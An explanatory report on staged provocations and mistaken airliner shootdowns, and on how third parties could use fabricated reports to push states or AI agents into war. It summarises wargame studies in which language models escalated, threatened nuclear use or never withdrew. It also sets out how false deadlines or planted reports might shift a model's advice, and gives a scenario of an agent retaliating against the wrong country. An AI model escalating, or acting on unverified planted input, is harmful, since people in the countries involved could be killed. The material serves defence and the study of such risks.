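Russia invaded on 24 February. The disclosures had not prevented the war or persuaded every ally that it was coming. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told Le Monde that his services had expected Russia to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would cost too much. The warnings probably made the staged stories less believable abroad, though the stories were so clumsy that they might have failed anyway.

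### Did any of these tricks cause a war?

Most of the attackers in these cases had already chosen war, although people often cite the cases as proof that a fake attack can start one. The Nuremberg judges (text also on PHDN) found that shortly before 22 August Hitler had settled the date for attacking Poland. On 22 August he promised his commanders a propaganda reason for the war, "never mind whether it be plausible or not". In May he had told his generals that the disputes over Danzig and the Polish Corridor were only pretexts, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Die Ansprache Hitlers vor den Oberbefehlshabern (22. August 1939)*. He ordered the invasion on 25 August and withdrew the order at the last minute, so he had decided on war before Gleiwitz.

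The Soviet Union could not have prepared its invasion of Finland in the four days after Mainila. Russia had spent months massing troops before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The leaders who chose these wars knew that the incidents were false, or did not care, and the staging was aimed at everyone else. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a false incident could push a government into a war it did not want.

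Mukden is a partial exception, because the cabinet in Tokyo wanted to limit the fighting. But its consul in Mukden quickly warned that the army was behind the incident. The cabinet gave way mainly because the army kept advancing and much of the Japanese public supported it, so the officers didn't need to deceive Tokyo for long.

The Gulf of Tonkin is the strongest evidence against the objection, even though it involved no staging. Johnson did not retaliate for the real attack on 2 August, but he bombed North Vietnam after a report of a second attack that never happened. The false report probably changed what he did that week. Still, his aides had drafted a resolution for Congress months earlier, so he was hardly an unwilling leader.

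A staged attack that completely fooled a government that didn't want war might still be recorded as genuine. Historians know about Gleiwitz because Germany lost the war and a participant talked. The lack of clear cases is a reason not to overstate the danger, but it doesn't show that such a trick would fail. A military agent could also be fooled into attacking before its government had decided anything.

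### Four questions about an apparent provocation

"Who benefits?" is among the weakest questions for recognising a staged provocation, though it is usually the first one asked. A government that wants a war gains from a real attack as well as from a fake one. The apparent beneficiary may also be innocent if a third party wants two others to fight. A record of earlier staging is more useful. Officers of the Kwantung Army killed Zhang Xueliang's father in 1928 by bombing his train near Mukden, which was a good reason to doubt the army's account of the 1931 railway explosion there.

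A response that came before the event is much stronger evidence of staging, but the analyst has to rule out ordinary preparation. The Lytton Commission noted how quickly and precisely the Japanese army carried out its plan at Mukden, but any army may have a plan for trouble near its bases. An announcement that refers to a particular emergency before it happens, as Pushilin's did, is harder to explain innocently.

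Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst starts with a 20% probability (odds of 1 to 4) that an incident was staged. If the accuser benefits in 95% of staged incidents and 50% of genuine ones, finding a benefit has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 and raises the probability to about 32%. The analyst then finds that the accuser recorded a statement about the incident two days before it happened. If such a trace turns up in 20% of staged incidents and 0.5% of genuine ones, where a clock was wrong or somebody reused a file, the likelihood ratio is 40 and the probability rises to 95%. If the analyst had looked and found no such trace, the probability would have fallen only from 32% to about 28%, because most people who stage an incident avoid leaving one.

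Unusually complete evidence can be a sign of staging, because genuine attacks usually produce gaps and contradictions at first. Before one of the German border incidents, the head of the Gestapo had planned the bodies, the press visit and the police report. This clue is weaker now that bystanders film almost everything, and a well-documented attack may be a real one that happened in a busy street.

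*Can anyone inspect the scene?* Finland's offer of a joint inquiry into the Mainila shelling would have been much riskier if its guns had fired than if they had not. The offer therefore supported its denial, and Moscow's silence counted against the accusation. A government may still have honest reasons to refuse an inspection, such as secret equipment at the scene or continuing fighting. Inspectors who are admitted must choose for themselves where to go and whom to question, unlike the correspondents whom German officials escorted to Gleiwitz. They should also ask for the names of the dead. Soviet officials said four soldiers had been killed at Mainila, but might have struggled to name them.

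### When an agent reads the evidence first

An agent can help most with timing. It can compare the claimed date of an event with the creation dates of thousands of files, or search for an earlier copy of an image. It can do this only if the collection software keeps the original file. Many messaging services remove metadata, and a system that stored only a transcript of Pushilin's words would have lost the date that exposed him.

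Dates and times also need interpretation. Yrjö-Koskinen gave the time of the Mainila shots in Soviet time, and an agent that confused two time zones could wrongly conclude that a response came before the event. Metadata can be edited, so a plausible date is weak evidence that a recording is genuine, and an adversary could give a genuine recording an impossible date to discredit it. Staff should look for other evidence of the timing, such as weather, shadows or an independent witness.

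Staff should apply the question about completeness to the original items, not to an agent's summary of them. A summary removes repetition and smooths over disagreements, so honest but messy evidence may look scripted. Untidy text is no longer much reassurance either, because an adversary can now generate a dozen witness statements with realistic disagreements at almost no cost.

Inspection still works, but there may be no physical site to visit. If a log records an attack on a network, an outsider needs access to the machine that produced the log, or to a separate machine that recorded the same traffic. An agent that has read only the log has not independently checked whether the attack happened. The agent may also produce a convincing motive for whichever side the analyst suspects, which makes asking who benefits even less reliable.

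### When the victim's own agent fires

The Soviet Union had to shell its own side of the border because Finland would not fire across it. If an AI agent had been advising Finnish gunners, the Soviet Union could have fed it false reports of an attack forming at Mainila. If an officer had then approved the agent's recommendation to fire, the border guards would have logged Finnish shots, and a joint inquiry would have traced the shells to a Finnish gun, confirming Molotov's accusation that Finland had fired.

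In that case, inspecting the scene would establish who fired but not why, because the staged part would be in what the agent had read. Investigators would need the context record, which stores everything the agent had read, been told and done. They could then check whether the reports about Mainila were too complete, for example because several new sources had described the same target within an hour. But Finland might not want to show that record to a country preparing to invade it.

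Asking about timing would still work well. Soviet troops would have been massing before the shots, and a draft of Molotov's note might already have existed. An accusation that correctly named the target before Finland fired would be especially incriminating. Asking who benefits would still point towards Moscow, but no more strongly than if Finnish gunners had made an honest mistake.

Keeping guns out of range, as Mannerheim did, is a better defence than any of these questions. He had ordered them back to prevent an incident, and no false report could have made a battery 20 kilometres from the border hit Mainila. A modern force could likewise keep weapons that an agent helps to direct out of range of a tense border, or block them from firing across it until a separate headquarters agrees. This has a real military drawback, because guns that far back are slower to help if an invasion comes.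 Mannerheim's order did not save Finland from invasion, but it let the Finnish government truthfully deny the shelling within a day. If the government's own AI agent had caused the shots, it would have had to start by admitting that they were Finnish.

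## Judging whether a third party is trying to start a war

A third party might try to start a war between two other states while staying out of it, which strategists call a catalytic war. The countries that staged border incidents in the 1930s, by contrast, fought in the wars that followed. No nuclear catalytic war has ever happened, so the case for worrying about one rests mostly on theory and simulations. Staff still need to think about the possibility before a crisis, because ignoring it could lead them to punish the wrong country, while always suspecting a third party would give every guilty country an excuse.

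### Where the idea came from

The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn listed catalytic war as one of four categories of war in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). The others were accidental war, war by miscalculation and a calculated first strike, according to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a collection of highlights from Kahn's books. Kobe's academic article *A theory of catalytic war* also appeared in 1962.

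The word "catalytic" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed itself. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A bomb hidden on a ship would not show who had sent it, and each superpower already expected the worst of the other. Kahn warned that once small countries had nuclear weapons, both real accidents and "arranged accidents" would become more likely.

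Wohlstetter's summary gives the First World War as an example of a war started by a third party. Nobody disguised the killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 as the work of another great power, and alliances did much to turn it into a wider war. Deception is therefore only one way to start a catalytic war, but it is the one that matters most to staff who check what an agent has read.

Kahn did not think even a nuclear explosion would automatically lead to a larger war. In *On Escalation* (1965), he wrote that if the nuclear powers had reliable command systems, they would probably be "extraordinarily cautious" after an exchange.

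More recent writing also uses "catalytic" in a different sense. In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang describes a catalytic posture, in which a small nuclear state uses its weapons mainly to make a stronger patron intervene. The patron knows which state is pressuring it to intervene. In the 1980s, for example, South Africa planned to reveal its secret bombs to Western governments if it came under serious threat.

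### Why Johnson thinks it has become easier

In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, James Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many people considered the Cold War idea of catalytic nuclear war unworkable. He argues that a third party no longer needs a bomb to try to start such a war, because it can try to convince one nuclear state that another is about to attack. In his view, this is becoming easier than building a nuclear weapon or a "dirty bomb".

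In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Johnson describes three problems. Nuclear command systems, many of which also serve conventional forces, collect more data than officers can check. As these systems become more automated, operators may trust them too much. False stories, images and recordings have become easier to make and spread. He thinks each problem makes the others worse, especially in a crisis, when leaders are tired and have little time.

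In one of his invented scenarios, a third party floods social media and open mapping sites with false images of a country's mobile missile launchers moving. The country's rival can't tell whether the images are real, and its generals persuade it to strike first. In another, somebody leaks a fake video of one side's commanders planning an attack into the other side's AI-assisted intelligence system. He also describes a "double-sided" attack, in which a third party attacks both states and makes each blame the other.

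Johnson's real example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was false. The example shows that a crude fake can fool a minister, though he only posted a warning and the correction came before anyone took more serious action.

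Most of what Johnson says about AI is about creating a lie and getting it to the right people. This part of his argument is the strongest and is supported by the research on poisoned archives. He has less evidence that a leader would launch an attack before checking the information. He also warned in *In the AI age, the world must work together* (Johnson, 2021) that fears and expectations of military AI were well ahead of what it could do, particularly in nuclear matters. AI has improved greatly since then, but that isn't evidence that nuclear forces now rely on it.

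Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) discusses catalytic escalation alongside accidental and inadvertent escalation, and notes that one crisis can involve more than one of them. A third party's carefully planned attack may cause a war that neither of the two states fighting it intended.

### Five links

A false act can lead to armed retaliation against the wrong country only if five steps happen in order. The percentages below are illustrative, and each is conditional on all the steps above it having happened.

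| Link | Illustrative chance | Defence that cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Access:** the false material reaches a system or person that the state relies on | 50% | Limits on what can enter an archive or network |
| **Belief:** staff accept that the act is real | 40% | Evidence from a sensor the adversary can't reach |
| **Blame:** they attribute it to the wrong country | 50% | Treating a third party as a separate explanation and looking for evidence of one |
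| **Retaliation:** somebody orders an armed response | 10% | Limits on who can order a strike, and less drastic responses |
| **No correction:** the truth doesn't arrive in time | 30% | A delay before any irreversible step, and a way to reach the accused country |

The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%. It can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step, which here is retaliation, at 10%.

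If AI made access and belief certain, the chance of success would rise fivefold, to 1.5%. If the state then introduced a rule that cut the chance of retaliation from 10% to 2%, the chance of success would fall back to 0.3%. A state can therefore offset a large improvement in fakes without getting better at detecting them.

A crisis is more dangerous because it makes several links more likely to succeed at once, so a third party would have good reason to wait for one. If access stays at 50% and the other four links rise to 70%, 80%, 40% and 60%, the chance of success becomes 6.7%, about 22 times as high as before, although no single link's probability more than quadrupled.

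The links may also share a cause. An intruder who can plant a report in an archive may be able to hide the correction too. If so, staff who estimate the probability of each link separately, as if the intruder weren't already inside, will underestimate the overall probability.

The 0.3% applies before an attempt begins. Once a false act is on the screen and staff believe it, only three links remain, and the chance of retaliation against the wrong country is 1.5% in quiet times and about 19% in a crisis. But staff can't use the calculation to work out how likely it is that a particular incident is false, because that depends partly on how often third parties try, which nobody knows.

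### Looking for the same trick on the other side

If a third party frames a country well, the result will look much like a real attack by that country. The double-sided attack that Johnson describes is easier to recognise, because each state should hold false evidence against the other, and the two sets of evidence may share an author, source or time.

In an illustrative case, staff think a deliberate attack by their rival is 20 times as likely as a third-party operation. They then find that the rival received a false warning about them in the same hour, from the same source as the warning they received. They would expect to find this in 40% of third-party operations but only 1% of deliberate attacks. The likelihood ratio is therefore 40, which raises the odds of a third-party operation from 1:20 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%.

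If the rival only says that it received such a warning, the evidence is much weaker, because a guilty rival could say so too. If a guilty rival would make this claim after 20% of deliberate attacks, the ratio falls to 2 and the probability of a third party to about 9%. Staff therefore need to see the warning itself and work out where it came from, though both countries may be reluctant to allow this. If they find no matching warning, a third party may still have deceived just one side.

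### Models in simulated crises

A language model could affect the decision to retaliate if staff ask it what to do. Researchers have tested this mostly by having models play national leaders.

In each game of an early and influential study by Rivera and colleagues (2024), one of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from negotiations to nuclear attack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), all the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained with human feedback, escalated the most.

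*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies from 2024 in its literature review. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame. Shrivastava and colleagues found that models changed their decisions when given a reworded prompt or the same prompt again. Newer models have long since replaced those in all three studies.

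Elbaum and Panter then tried to make a model less aggressive without retraining it. They repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games for each change. One change was lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Another was adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt of about 1,800 words.

| Version | Average escalation score |
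|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Added advice from research on escalation | about 5.9 |
| Asked to balance its goals against the risks | 4.61 |
| Asked to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |

The last version cut the score by 57%, and no country used a nuclear weapon in any of its games. Ten games with one small model are too little evidence for Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The scoring also rewards disarmament and doesn't measure whether a country achieved its goals, so a model that disarmed during a real invasion could score well.

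These changes also would not remove a false report. A model gives more consistent answers at a low temperature, so if its input describes an attack that never happened, it may give the same bad advice more reliably. The request to de-escalate might help more, because it applies even when the model treats the report as true.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, used newer models and a more realistic crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side announced its intentions and separately chose its action, so it could bluff. Threats led the opponent to escalate more often than to comply. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing.

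Deadlines made a large difference. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne describes one model that seemed passive without a deadline but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. An adversary might therefore change a model's advice by falsely reporting that time was running out, although Payne didn't test this.

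Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the countries and wording, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. This rate rose for three of the eight models when the researchers added sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as an option. A planted report that made a crisis look like a fight for survival might have a similar effect.

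All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. An officer who asks once may therefore get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. Asking several times would reveal the inconsistency, but five matching answers wouldn't show that the report they were based on was true.

None of these studies included a third party planting false reports. The closest parallel is the random accidents in Payne's game, which sometimes replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent saw a real attack and had to guess whether it was intended. In a catalytic attack, the accused country might not have attacked at all, and its leaders might not know why they were being blamed.

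Researchers could test whether a false report changes a model's advice by running the same crisis with and without the report, then sending a correction to see whether the advice changes back. The test should also let the model ask for more evidence. The five escalation choices used by Jensen and colleagues ranged from no escalation to nuclear use, and did not include checking the report first.

Even that test would be weak evidence of how a real staff would behave. A model playing a leader has no colleagues to argue with and would lose no one in a war. Each of Payne's games also produced a winner, which may have made escalation more attractive than it would be to a government. Payne warns that such simulations need to be calibrated against human reasoning. They can still show which kinds of false information are likely to make a model's advice more aggressive, so that staff know when to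 distrust it.

### Reasons to doubt that it would work

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, that people will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Models may still influence the assessments that leaders see. But leaders can ask for other evidence, wait or do nothing, and they have an overwhelming reason to be sure before using a nuclear weapon.

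The third party also risks making enemies of both states if they discover what it did. Suppose an attacker with the 0.3% chance above keeps trying, and each failure has a 10% chance of exposing it. It would succeed before being caught only about 3% of the time. With no risk of exposure, it would have about a 26% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Fear of discovery therefore strongly deters most governments, but only weakly deters a terrorist group that wants the credit or a country that is already losing a war.

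States have also refrained from using force after serious attacks, even when they were fairly sure who was responsible. North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, and President Nixon did not strike back. In 2010, an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan, killing 46 sailors. After an international investigation, South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo but responded with trade restrictions rather than force. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argues that leaders can step back from war if they understand how pressure and restraint work together.

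The 2019 clash between India and Pakistan is a harder case for the sceptics. That February, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan and bombed a site there 12 days later, and Pakistan launched its own air strikes the next day. A small group's attack had led two nuclear powers to bomb each other. However, the attack was real and India believed that Pakistan had protected the group, so this was not simply a third party framing an innocent state. Neither country used nuclear weapons, which fits Kahn's view that states can remain cautious after fighting has begun.

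The sceptics are probably right that one fake is very unlikely to start a nuclear war between states that are otherwise at peace. They have less reason to be confident that a fake won't trigger retaliation that no president or prime minister has to approve.

### Retaliation further down

A faked attack that would never persuade a president might still provoke a response from a unit commander or an AI agent. American rules of engagement let a unit commander fire in self-defence without asking a political leader, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had only about a minute to decide. The Army's planned offensive cyber tool would work with little human oversight.

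In another example, an agent defends a military network and has permission to disable any foreign server that attacks it. A third party makes an attack appear to come from a neighbouring country. If access, belief and blame keep their original values, but the chance of retaliation and the chance that nobody corrects the error both rise to 90%, the agent retaliates against the wrong country in about 8% of the third party's attempts, 27 times as often as in the original example. These numbers are also illustrative.

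The neighbour may lose only one server and might ignore the loss. If it responded with armed force in 5% of such cases, the chance of armed conflict would be about 0.4% per attempt, slightly more than the chance of armed retaliation in the original example. The third party would have created this risk without deceiving any national leader.

The neighbour's investigators would also find a real attack on the server and correctly identify the country that carried it out. From then on, each state could respond to real attacks by the other, and the third party wouldn't need to fake anything more.

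The agent could safely be allowed to block traffic and disconnect its own side's machines, since staff can quickly undo both. Someone outside the unit should have to approve any action on a machine in another country before the agent takes it, and should first ask who else could have sent the traffic. While the agent waits for approval, the attack may continue from another server, and some of the network may have to stay offline.

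## Telling a mistake from an intended attack

When one country's forces kill another country's people, the victims' government has to judge whether the attackers meant to. Five airliner shootdowns are the best-documented cases, because airliners carry recorders, radars track them and international rules call for an inquiry. In all five, somebody chose to fire, so a "mistake" here means that they believed the target was something else. No inquiry has found that anyone planted false data to cause any of the five shootdowns.

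### Korean Air Lines 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Boeing 747 near Sakhalin island, killing all 269 people aboard. The airliner had drifted off its route from Anchorage to Seoul and crossed Soviet territory. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, found that Soviet command staff had assumed it was an RC-135, an American reconnaissance aircraft. According to ICAO's findings, reprinted by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they also mistook a climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet for an evasive manoeuvre, although air traffic controllers in Tokyo had cleared it.

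The fighter pilot, Gennadiy Osipovich, fired his cannon and flashed his lights, but nobody called the airliner on the emergency radio frequency. It was about to leave Soviet airspace, so the command staff did not make every effort to identify it, although some doubt apparently remained. Osipovich had also struggled with inaccurate data from Soviet radars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* (2013). In 1996 he told The New York Times that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian aircraft type, but thought it could still be on a military mission. The officers who ordered the attack may therefore have been more mistaken than the pilot.

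Moscow first announced that an intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It admitted the shootdown on 6 September and claimed that the airliner had been spying. American officials at first wrongly said that there was no sign of warning shots. They corrected this on 11 September after listening again to an intercepted recording of the Soviet pilot.

Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders within about two months, but Russia did not hand them to ICAO until January 1993, as ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* records. The data showed that the autopilot had held one compass heading for almost the whole flight, and ICAO found no evidence that the crew had noticed. A dissenting text in the same archive, apparently from a Russian commission, suggests that the crew may have chosen the route, but concedes that the evidence is incomplete.

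### Iran Air 655, minute by minute

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and warplanes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The sequence below uses Iranian time and nautical miles.

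- 10:17. The ship's radar detects the Airbus at 47 miles. It is 27 minutes behind schedule and sending a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The radar can't show how large it is.
- 10:20. A crew member reports a second code, Mode II-1100, which the ship associates with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis never records this code from the Airbus.
- 10:21. The Vincennes tells its headquarters that an F-14 is approaching. One officer jumps up and says it may be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him.
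- 10:22. The aircraft passes 20 miles, the range at which Rogers had said he would fire, but he waits. Aegis shows it climbing through about 10,000 feet.
- 10:23. Inside 15 miles, the officer who passes on tactical information begins reporting that its altitude is falling. Aegis shows it above 11,000 feet and still climbing.
- 10:24. The ship fires two missiles. They hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet and kill all 290 people aboard.

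Fogarty could explain the false code fairly well. The crew member had selected the aircraft on his equipment, but for almost 90 seconds the equipment stayed set to pick up replies from the area around the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a signal from a military aircraft parked there. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry, found this plausible but noted that nobody could verify where the signal came from.

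The reported descent was harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced of a threat unconsciously makes new information fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the officer might have read out the range, which was falling, and others might have mistaken it for altitude. Three more crew members supported the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently.

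Several crew members remembered the Airbus being at 7,800 feet when the ship launched its missiles. The tapes show that it passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The crew members probably remembered a real altitude but assigned it to the wrong moment. Without the tapes, their agreement would have looked like strong evidence of an attack dive.

Captain Rogers's large displays couldn't show altitude in real time. His air-defence adviser could have read the correct altitude on his own console, but he trusted the report. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. But trusting the machine can also lead to a mistaken attack, as it did in 2003 when a Patriot crew trusted its system and killed two British airmen.

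### What the tapes left open

The tapes did not record what Rogers and his two closest advisers had on their screens, which matters because the US Navy's history office offers another explanation for the reported descent. The Airbus's track number was first 4474, and the system later changed it to 4131. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1*, Rogers asked about 4474 after the system had given that number to an American jet, and he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

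Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared a track number during the relevant minutes. But his own timeline shows that at 10:22 a crew member briefly selected track 4474, an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. This supports the part of the Navy historians' account in which the number was in use for another aircraft, but it doesn't show what anyone told Rogers.

Another ship, USS Sides, was tracking the Airbus. Its captain saw a gradual climb and no sign of a fighter's radar, and judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes had better information.

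### Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014

On 17 July 2014, a Buk anti-aircraft missile brought down a Malaysian Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people aboard died. No member of the launcher's crew has testified in public, so outsiders don't know exactly what they saw. A Buk launcher working without its usual search radar gives its crew a narrow view of the sky. Separatists had shot down several Ukrainian military aircraft in the weeks before.

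Within an hour or so, a post on a social media page linked to the separatist commander Igor Girkin said that separatists had shot down an An-26, a military transport plane. The post disappeared after it became clear that the wreckage was from an airliner. On 21 July, Russia's defence ministry suggested that a Ukrainian fighter had been near the airliner, and pointed to Ukrainian Buk missile batteries.

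The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon in October 2015, partly from the shape of metal fragments in the wreckage and the crew's bodies. An international team of prosecutors and police used intercepted calls, photographs and videos to trace the launcher to a Russian army brigade. In 2022 a court in The Hague convicted Girkin and two other men, in their absence, of murder. The judges thought the attackers had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but ruled that this did not excuse them, because they had no legal right to shoot down any aircraft.

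The ICAO Council and the European Court of Human Rights both found Russia responsible for the downing of flight MH17 in 2025, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). The Court also thought it most likely that the aircraft had been misidentified. Russia still blames Ukraine. According to *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, Russia announced in September 2025 that it had challenged the ICAO decision at the International Court of Justice, and on 29 June 2026 it filed a memorandum there setting out its evidence.

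### Ukraine International 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. Iran's final report, published in March 2021, found that the crew had not realigned its radar with north after the unit moved. The error was more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the city looked like a target flying towards it. The operator reported the target, but recordings from the command centre showed that the message never arrived, and he fired without permission.

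Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault, and the head of the civil aviation authority called a missile strike scientifically impossible. On 9 January, Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, said intelligence indicated that an Iranian missile had hit the aircraft, but that the attack might well have been unintentional. The same day, The New York Times verified a video of the missile strike. Iran admitted the shootdown on 11 January.

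The cause of the mistake remains disputed, because the account of the misaligned radar comes from Iran. In May 2021 an Ontario judge ruled that the attack had probably been intentional, in a case that Iran did not defend. A month later the Canadian government's forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, though it held Iran's leaders responsible for the conditions that led to it. An Iranian military court sentenced ten people in 2023. In March 2025 the ICAO Council rejected Iran's objection to hearing a complaint by Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice.

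### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024

On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Preliminary findings suggest that a Russian Pantsir-S air-defence system hit the plane near Grozny and that electronic warfare had disrupted the plane's communications, according to Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026). Russia said its forces had been repelling Ukrainian drones, but no public report shows what the battery's crew saw.

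Russia's aviation agency first suggested a bird strike, which may have started as an honest error because the pilots had reported one by radio. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace, but did not say that his forces had hit the aircraft. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, then said that Russia had shot it down unintentionally and accused Moscow of trying to hush the matter up. In October 2025, Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded close to the aircraft.

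The two governments agreed on compensation in April 2026, according to Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026), but Kazakhstan's investigation was still open on 1 May. The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026) notes that the investigating commission includes Russian representatives. These representatives have access to information that outsiders lack, but they also have an interest in the result.

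### The five compared

| Flight | What the shooters believed, and why | First official account | Admission or fuller account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | An American spy plane. They misread a routine climb. | The intruder flew away | Admission after 5 days, recorders after 9 years | Intercepts proved the attack. Recorders and ground tapes explained most of it. |
| Iran Air 655 | An Iranian F-14. They attached a stray code to it and reported a false descent. | The aircraft was diving outside its air corridor | Admission the same day, corrected details after 47 days | The ship's tapes disproved the descent but did not fully explain it. |
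| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Probably a Ukrainian military aircraft. The crew's data are unknown. | Russia pointed to Ukrainian forces | No Russian admission, Dutch report after 15 months | Fragments, calls and images identified the weapon and its route. |
| Ukraine International 752 | A hostile target heading for Tehran. Their radar was misaligned. | A technical fault | Admission after 3 days, final report after 14 months | Video and wreckage proved a missile strike. The misalignment rests on Iran's account. |
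| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | Possibly a Ukrainian drone. The battery's data are unpublished. | A bird strike | Partial apology after 3 days, missiles acknowledged after 9 months | Damage to the aircraft pointed to a missile. The final report was pending in May 2026. |

### The first 72 hours

The most useful early evidence of a mistake was a record the shooters made before they knew what they had hit. At 10:49, 25 minutes after firing, the crew of the Vincennes reported shooting down an F-14. This was hours before the ship's headquarters noted that an airliner was overdue in Dubai. The post about the An-26 is similar evidence. Neither record is conclusive, because somebody planning to attack an airliner could prepare a false report as cover. However, they would need to have it ready almost immediately after the attack.

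A denial is much weaker evidence than an early report of a military kill, because governments lie about mistakes as well as deliberate attacks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments deny responsibility after 80% of mistaken shootdowns and 90% of deliberate ones. A denial then multiplies the odds of a mistake by about 0.9, which hardly changes them. Suppose also that shooters report a military kill before the news breaks in 60% of mistakes but only 3% of deliberate attacks. Such a report multiplies the odds of a mistake by 20, raising even odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

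Investigators also learn little about intent from wreckage. They could identify the warhead using fragments from the Malaysian aircraft, but the fragments would have looked the same if the missile crew had known they were firing at an airliner. Tension doesn't settle the question either, since it makes both mistakes and deliberate attacks more likely. Unanswered radio warnings are weak evidence too. Fogarty thought the Iranian pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the emergency frequency.

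Trudeau suggested that the shootdown of an aircraft carrying Canadian citizens might have been unintentional, and Aliyev suggested that the shootdown of one carrying Azerbaijani citizens was unintentional. Both did so within four days and without needing the other government's admission. They could separate whether the other side fired from whether it knew what it was firing at, two questions that people often confuse after an attack.

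### What the false statements cost

The first American account of Iran Air 655 was wrong on several points that made the airliner look hostile. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, said it was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty instead found the airliner was climbing, inside the corridor and flying slower than Crowe had said.

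Crowe was probably repeating the ship's reports. But by the time Fogarty concluded that the crew had believed they were under attack, Iran had already heard several false claims in their defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Iran accused the United States of shooting the aircraft down deliberately. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired, which gave people another reason to distrust the original account.

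The Soviet government did itself even more harm by hiding the recordings of its officers' conversations for nearly a decade. The officers really had taken the Korean airliner for a reconnaissance aircraft, as ICAO later found, and the recordings were among the best evidence for this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet Story on KAL Shootdown Unravels With Transcripts' Release* treated the papers released in 1992 mainly as proof of a cover-up.

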